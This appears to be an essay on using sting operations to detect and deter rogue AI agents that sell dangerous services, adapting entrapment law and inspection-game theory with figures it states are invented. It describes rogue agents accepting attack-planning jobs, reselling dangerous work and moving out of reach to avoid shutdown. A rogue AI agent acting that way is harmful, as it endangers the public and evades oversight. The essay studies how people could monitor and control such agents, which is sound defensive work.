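The actions that best deter sellers often make it harder to learn about them. A defender who traces a seller to a hosting company can have the server switched off, or leave it running to see what else the seller does. Before that, the defender has to decide whether to announce that it is posing as a client or keep this secret. As before, the figures for AI sellers are invented.

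### How the two functions conflict

Hay describes the conflict in terms of what criminals believe. Both kinds of defender need convincing disguises, but one who wants to learn should make sellers underestimate the risk of a sting, so that they treat a sting as an ordinary job. A defender who wants to deter should make sellers overestimate that risk, so that they treat ordinary jobs as possible stings.

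Defenders trying to learn also measure success differently from those trying to deter. If only two of the 50 sellers approached accept, a defender trying to learn has mostly wasted its effort, while one trying to deter may consider that a success. Suppose each sting costs $20,000. If 80% of sellers accept, the defender spends $25,000 per seller caught. If publicity cuts the acceptance rate to 10%, it spends $200,000 per seller caught.

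Hay finds a second conflict more troubling. To deter crime, police stings have to copy every kind of offer that real criminals make, because people can safely accept any kind that police never make. But some real offers work on people who would normally obey the law. Hay's example is a terrorist group that uses threats to get help. If undercover agents made the same threats, people might learn to resist them, but the agents would also catch frightened people whom no terrorist would have approached. A defender who only wants to learn can avoid such offers, since accepting one reveals little about a person.

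With AI agents, lies may cause more trouble than threats. A real client might lie about what a job is for. If defenders never tell such lies in their stings, they can't deter sellers from taking these jobs carelessly. But if they do tell them, they will catch harmless agents that believed the lie.

### When to act on a discovery

Shutting down a seller ends what the defender can learn from it, and may warn the rest of its fleet. Waiting leaves it free to serve real clients. A simple rule is to wait another week only if:

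I > rH + mA

- I is the value of what the defender expects to learn that week.
- r is the chance that waiting leads to an attack that acting now would have prevented, and H is the harm from the attack.
- m is the chance that the seller moves out of reach during the week, and A is the value of being able to shut it down.

Suppose ten sellers share three genuine clients a year, so each serves one about every three years. If 1% of these contracts lead to an attack that does $10 billion of harm, leaving one seller alone for a week costs about $580,000 on average. If the information gained by waiting another week is worth only $200,000, the defender should act at once.

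If the defender can watch the seller closely enough to stop nine out of ten dangerous contracts, the expected harm falls to $58,000. A 10% chance of losing a seller worth $300,000 to catch adds $30,000, which brings the total to $88,000, so waiting is worthwhile. If the information's value halves each week, it falls to $100,000 in the second week and $50,000 in the third, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the defender should act after two weeks. The expected harm would be even lower if clients could easily go to another seller, because shutting this one down would then prevent less.

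A defender who weighs the value of waiting against its cost one week at a time may act too early. If the seller pays its most important supplier once a month, the defender may learn nothing until the payment in the fourth week. The defender should then compare the value of that payment record with the $352,000 cost of waiting four weeks.

Investigators who have spent months developing a source will want to keep it, so they can easily bias these estimates in their own favor. *The Political Economy of Entrapment* (McAdams, 2005) describes an extreme case from Boston. Two FBI agents knew for weeks that their informants were threatening to kill a man named Deegan, and never warned him. After the informants murdered him in 1965, the agents helped conceal the truth to protect them. Four other men received life sentences for the murder, and two of them died in prison. A defender watching an AI seller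 should probably let someone outside the investigation estimate r and H.

### How learning can help deterrence

Hay treats the rate at which people accept offers as fixed, but sellers and defenders respond to each other. *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) criticises economists for overlooking this kind of response. A driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of meeting police as fixed, like the chance of rain, because police patrol less when nobody speeds. Tsebelis calls this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone on his island until he found a footprint.

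The same thing can happen with stings. If sellers accept everything, stings are very productive, so the defender runs more of them. Sellers then start refusing and the stings stop producing anything, so the defender cuts back and sellers start accepting again. The only stable outcome in this "inspection game" is for both sides to act partly at random, each in proportions that mean the other does equally well with either of its two choices.

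As before, q is the sting share, G the gain and S the sanction, but this version leaves out deposits and the cost of the work. Let a be the fraction of offers that sellers accept, k the cost of a sting and V its value to the defender if the seller accepts. Then:

- The seller is indifferent at the break-even sting share, which here is q = G/(G + S).
- A sting is worth aV − k to the defender, and not running one is worth zero. The defender is indifferent when a = k/V.

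The acceptance rate doesn't depend on the sanction. If a sting costs $20,000 and a successful one is worth $200,000, sellers accept 10% of offers. The table shows what happens when one number changes and the gain stays at $100,000.

| | Sting share (q) | Acceptance rate (a) |
|---|---|---|
| S = $100,000, k = $20,000, V = $200,000 | 50% | 10% |
| Sanction rises to $900,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Value of a successful sting doubles to $400,000 | 50% | 5% |
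| Cost of a sting halves to $10,000 | 50% | 5% |

In Tsebelis's paradox, a larger penalty deters sellers at first, but the defender then gains less from each sting and runs fewer, until sellers are as willing to offend as before. Tsebelis argues that reducing offences requires changing the payoffs of whoever does the monitoring.

When the seller is an AI, much of V is information. A defender that learns more from each seller it catches is willing to run more stings against reluctant sellers, so sellers have to be more reluctant. Learning can therefore support deterrence, even though the two need different publicity. Better tracing helps because it increases both the sanction and the value of a successful sting. Automated conversations, like those that extracted bank details from scammers, help by lowering k.

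A 10% acceptance rate is still dangerous if clients can keep trying. A client who approaches ten sellers that decide independently has a 65% chance of finding one that accepts. The acceptance rate would be lower if the defender counted the value of preventing attacks. Suppose catching a seller reduces the chance of a $10 billion attack by one in 10,000. That adds $1 million to V, and the acceptance rate falls to 1.7%. A police unit judged only by arrests has no reason to count that $1 million.

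Refusals can also be informative, because a seller that turns down a job has still revealed that it exists and how to contact it. If a refusal is worth v to the defender, the acceptance rate becomes:

a = (k − v)/(V − v)

With v at $10,000, the rate falls from 10% to 5.3%. If v is as large as the cost of the sting, the rate falls to zero. The defender would then keep running stings even if every seller refused, so sellers couldn't expect the stings to stop.

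### Does the paradox hold?

Tsebelis shows that his result holds even if people don't calculate perfectly and simply switch to whatever has been working better. As indirect evidence, he cites studies of real crime that had found no clear effect from harsher penalties, though there are many other possible reasons for that.

The political scientist William Bianco objected that the game should be played repeatedly, in an exchange published as *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990). In a repeated game, a defender that will face the same fleets for years has a reason to keep running stings that lose money now, if they give it a reputation for persistence.

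The paradox also assumes that the defender can reach the break-even sting share. Against a seller with $500 to lose, that share is over 99% when the work costs nothing. If the defender can only reach 50%, the seller accepts every offer. Raising the sanction above $100,000 would then cut the acceptance rate from 100% to 10%. The paradox applies only once the sanction is that high, so it is no reason to neglect sanctions against sellers that can be copied cheaply.

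In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested the game on 196 people in Leipzig. Participants earned money in a quiz, and then half could steal from one another while the other half could pay to inspect them. A theft gained the thief 5 points, and the punishment was 6 points in some rounds and 25 in others. Caught thieves kept the 5 points, so the predicted inspection rate was the gain divided by the punishment, or 83% with the mild punishment and 20% with the harsh one. The predicted theft rate was 50% in both cases.

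Harsher punishment reduced inspections, but by less than the theory predicted. It also clearly reduced theft, although the theory predicted that it wouldn't. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because they aren't perfectly strategic.

*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested the other half of the theory on 200 people. When inspectors earned more for catching thieves, theft fell, as predicted. Inspections also rose, which the theory didn't predict.

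The experiments suggest that larger sanctions and higher pay for inspectors both reduce offences by people. Paying inspectors more is the safer choice, because theory also predicts that it reduces offences. AI sellers that calculate better than people might follow the paradox more closely, in which case a larger sanction would deter them only until the defender cut back on inspections.

### Promising a sting rate in advance

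A defender could avoid the paradox by fixing its sting share in advance and refusing to cut it. Tsebelis notes that police who patrol more often than the break-even rate can stop people offending altogether, but will then want to patrol less. The defender's commitment therefore has to be binding, as in the bribery model described earlier.

The sanction then matters again, because it determines how much the promise costs. In the earlier example with three genuine clients a year, one sting a year, costing only $20,000, was enough to deter a seller with $900,000 to lose. Deterring a seller with $500 to lose took about 52 stings a year, or just over $1 million. That may still be worth paying to prevent mass killing, but if deterrence works perfectly, the defender catches nobody and learns only from refusals.

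An agency that catches no offenders may struggle to keep its budget. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses a related problem, in which an authority hires someone to monitor for misbehaviour but sees only how many offenders they detect. The authority can't tell whether a low number means good behaviour or lazy monitoring. In this model, a larger expected punishment can weaken deterrence, because it reduces how much monitoring the authority can get the monitor to do.

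Each sting leaves a record of messages and perhaps payments, so a government could pay an agency for the number of convincing approaches it makes and have an auditor check a sample. Publishing the audited total would also help sellers believe the promise, without revealing which clients were false.

### Money and manufactured demand

Deposits are the most obvious cost of a sting, since a rogue AI agent can spend them on servers. They also make stings less attractive to run. If the defender loses a $20,000 deposit whenever a seller accepts, the acceptance rate in the inspection game rises from 10% to 11.1%.

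The work a seller does in a sting may be more dangerous than the money it earns. When Charles Nunez sold nine pipe bombs to an informant, the police took them away. If an AI seller wrote something dangerous for a defender, it would keep a copy and could sell it again. A sting should therefore stop before the seller does any dangerous work, even though a promise to do the work is weaker evidence, because the seller might only have been planning to take the deposit and disappear.

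Stings may also lead a seller to overestimate demand. If three genuine clients and 27 stings each offered a seller $100,000 in one year, the market would appear to be worth $3 million a year instead of $300,000. A seller that believed the larger figure might start specialising in such work, and a fleet could share that estimate with every instance.

Germany's nuclear stings raised this concern. Recorded smuggling fell after the 1996 ban on stings, which could mean that police had been creating the trade by posing as buyers, or only that they stopped finding it. Leonid Smirnov and others got the idea of stealing nuclear material from newspaper stories, not from police offers, though successful stings may have helped to supply those stories.

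Secrecy makes the problem of manufactured demand worse. A seller who knows that 90% of the clients are false can work out that the real market is small, but one who has never heard of stings will assume all 30 are real. Manufactured demand is therefore mainly a problem for stings meant for learning. A defender can limit it by approaching only sellers that already advertise the dangerous service, as the police did when they followed up reports about Nunez. Hay recommends concentrating on likely offenders for deterrence too, because stings aimed at everyone else waste resources.

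### Agencies that catch each other

Police sometimes injure their own undercover officers. McAdams cites two cases in which police shot undercover colleagues in the New York subway. Online, stings are more likely to cause confusion than injury. Suppose 27 of 30 apparent clients are stings, and 20 of 100 apparent sellers are decoys run by other agencies or security companies. If clients and sellers meet at random, 18% of meetings are between two defenders, and only 8% are between a genuine client and a genuine seller.

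Each defender might then report the other as a dangerous criminal, and both would greatly overestimate the size of the market. They could avoid this by sharing a list of their operations, but a leak would expose every operation at once. It might be safer for one trusted office to hold the list and disclose only whether a particular account belongs to a defender.

### Catching the wrong agent

In Tulia, Texas, an informant invented drug deals that led to the arrest of 12% of the town's black population. According to McAdams, 22 people went to prison before the case collapsed, and the victims later received $5 million. Even an honest defender looking for AI sellers could do similar harm, because rogue agents are probably rare and some harmless agents will fail the test.

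Hay gives a formula for this:

odds that the target is an offender = background odds × diagnosticity

The background odds come from everything known about the target apart from the sting. Diagnosticity is how many times more likely an offender is to take the bait than an innocent person. Suppose a defender tests 1,000 agents that offer services online, of which ten are willing rogue sellers. If 90% of the ten accept and 2% of the others accept by mistake, the diagnosticity is 45. The background odds are 10 to 990, so the odds after an acceptance are 45 times that, or about 0.45 to 1, which is a 31% chance that the agent is a willing seller. The defender would catch nine of the ten rogue sellers and about 20 harmless agents, most of which have owners.

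A second test with the same accuracy would raise the chance to about 95%, but only if the mistakes in the two tests were independent. An agent that misread the first request may well misread a similar one, and so may every other agent running the same model. The defender needs a different kind of evidence, such as a payment record or proof that nobody owns the agent.

A defender also learns less from a sting when the offer is unusually generous. Hay describes a case in which an undercover agent offered 20 kilograms of cocaine at an enormous discount to a man who had never trafficked drugs before. A court ruled that this was entrapment.

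Under Hay's rule, a sting is worth running if the number of offences it prevents for each innocent person punished is greater than the harm of punishing an innocent person divided by the harm of the offence. If wrongly shutting down a business costs $50,000 and an attack costs $10 billion, the rule allows up to 200,000 wrongful shutdowns to prevent one attack. This could justify almost any sting, especially since no one can count the attacks prevented. Hay warns that a more harmful offence doesn't always strengthen the case for a sting, because it tends to bring heavier penalties, which also fall on innocent people.

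### What entrapment protects

American courts limit stings mainly through the entrapment defence. McAdams opens with the case of Amy Lively, who was 21 and had recently attempted suicide when she met a man at a meeting for recovering addicts. She moved in with him and, at his request, twice sold cocaine to someone he called a friend. He was a police informant, and the buyer was an officer. Lively had no criminal record, and police had no prior reason to suspect her. The jury still rejected her entrapment claim, though a higher court overturned her conviction on other grounds.

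Most American courts use a "subjective" test, based on whether the defendant was already disposed to commit the crime. A few use an "objective" test, based on whether the police methods would have tempted a normally law-abiding person. McAdams thinks Lively would probably have won under the objective test.

Miceli considers two claims a defendant might make. One is that they would never have looked for a crime to commit without stings. In his model this can't be true, because stings make looking less attractive. The other is that they were looking but would have found no opportunity without the sting. This can be true, but Miceli doesn't think it should excuse them, since anyone who is looking might have found a real one.

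The first argument depends on offenders knowing about the stings. A seller that mistakes 27 stings for real clients could be drawn into a market it would otherwise have ignored. Miceli acknowledges that his model doesn't explain how innocent people get caught. But because false arrests weaken deterrence, the model implies that protecting innocent people makes stings more effective and gives police a reason to use more of them.

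A rogue AI agent would get no direct benefit from the entrapment defence. Hay observes that the defence seems to apply only to criminal prosecutions, and a defender can close an account or switch off a server without prosecuting anyone. The defender still has a practical reason to follow a similar rule, because stings deter sellers only if refusing to sell keeps them safe.

The entrapment defence matters more if a person turns out to be running the agent. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to earn money online and stops checking on it. The agent agrees to help a false client plan an attack, and police trace it to its owner. Under the subjective test, the agent's acceptance is weak evidence of the owner's disposition. The owner's instructions would be better evidence, since "earn money by writing code" suggests a very different disposition from "accept any job". Under the objective test, the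 court would have to decide whether to consider an offer's effect on a typical AI agent or only on a typical person.

Police may also have supplied something that the seller couldn't have obtained alone. In a case McAdams describes, Hemant Lakhani agreed to sell missiles to an undercover agent but couldn't find any for a year, so the FBI arranged for Russian undercover operatives to sell him one. He received 47 years in prison. Courts disagree about whether a conviction requires that the defendant could have committed the crime without the government's help. If a defender gave an AI seller the server or software it needed for a job, the sting would show that the seller was willing to do the job but not that it was dangerous.

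Entrapment law restricts punishment much more than learning. *Entrapment and the Problem of Deterring Police Misconduct* (Stevenson, 2004) points out that a successful entrapment defence doesn't exclude the further evidence a sting leads to, as an unconstitutional search would. Police can therefore risk an acquittal if the sting might reveal other crimes or incriminate someone else. Even if the agent's owner went free, police could still use what they had learned about the agent's hosting company, its payments and the other agents that shared its wallet.
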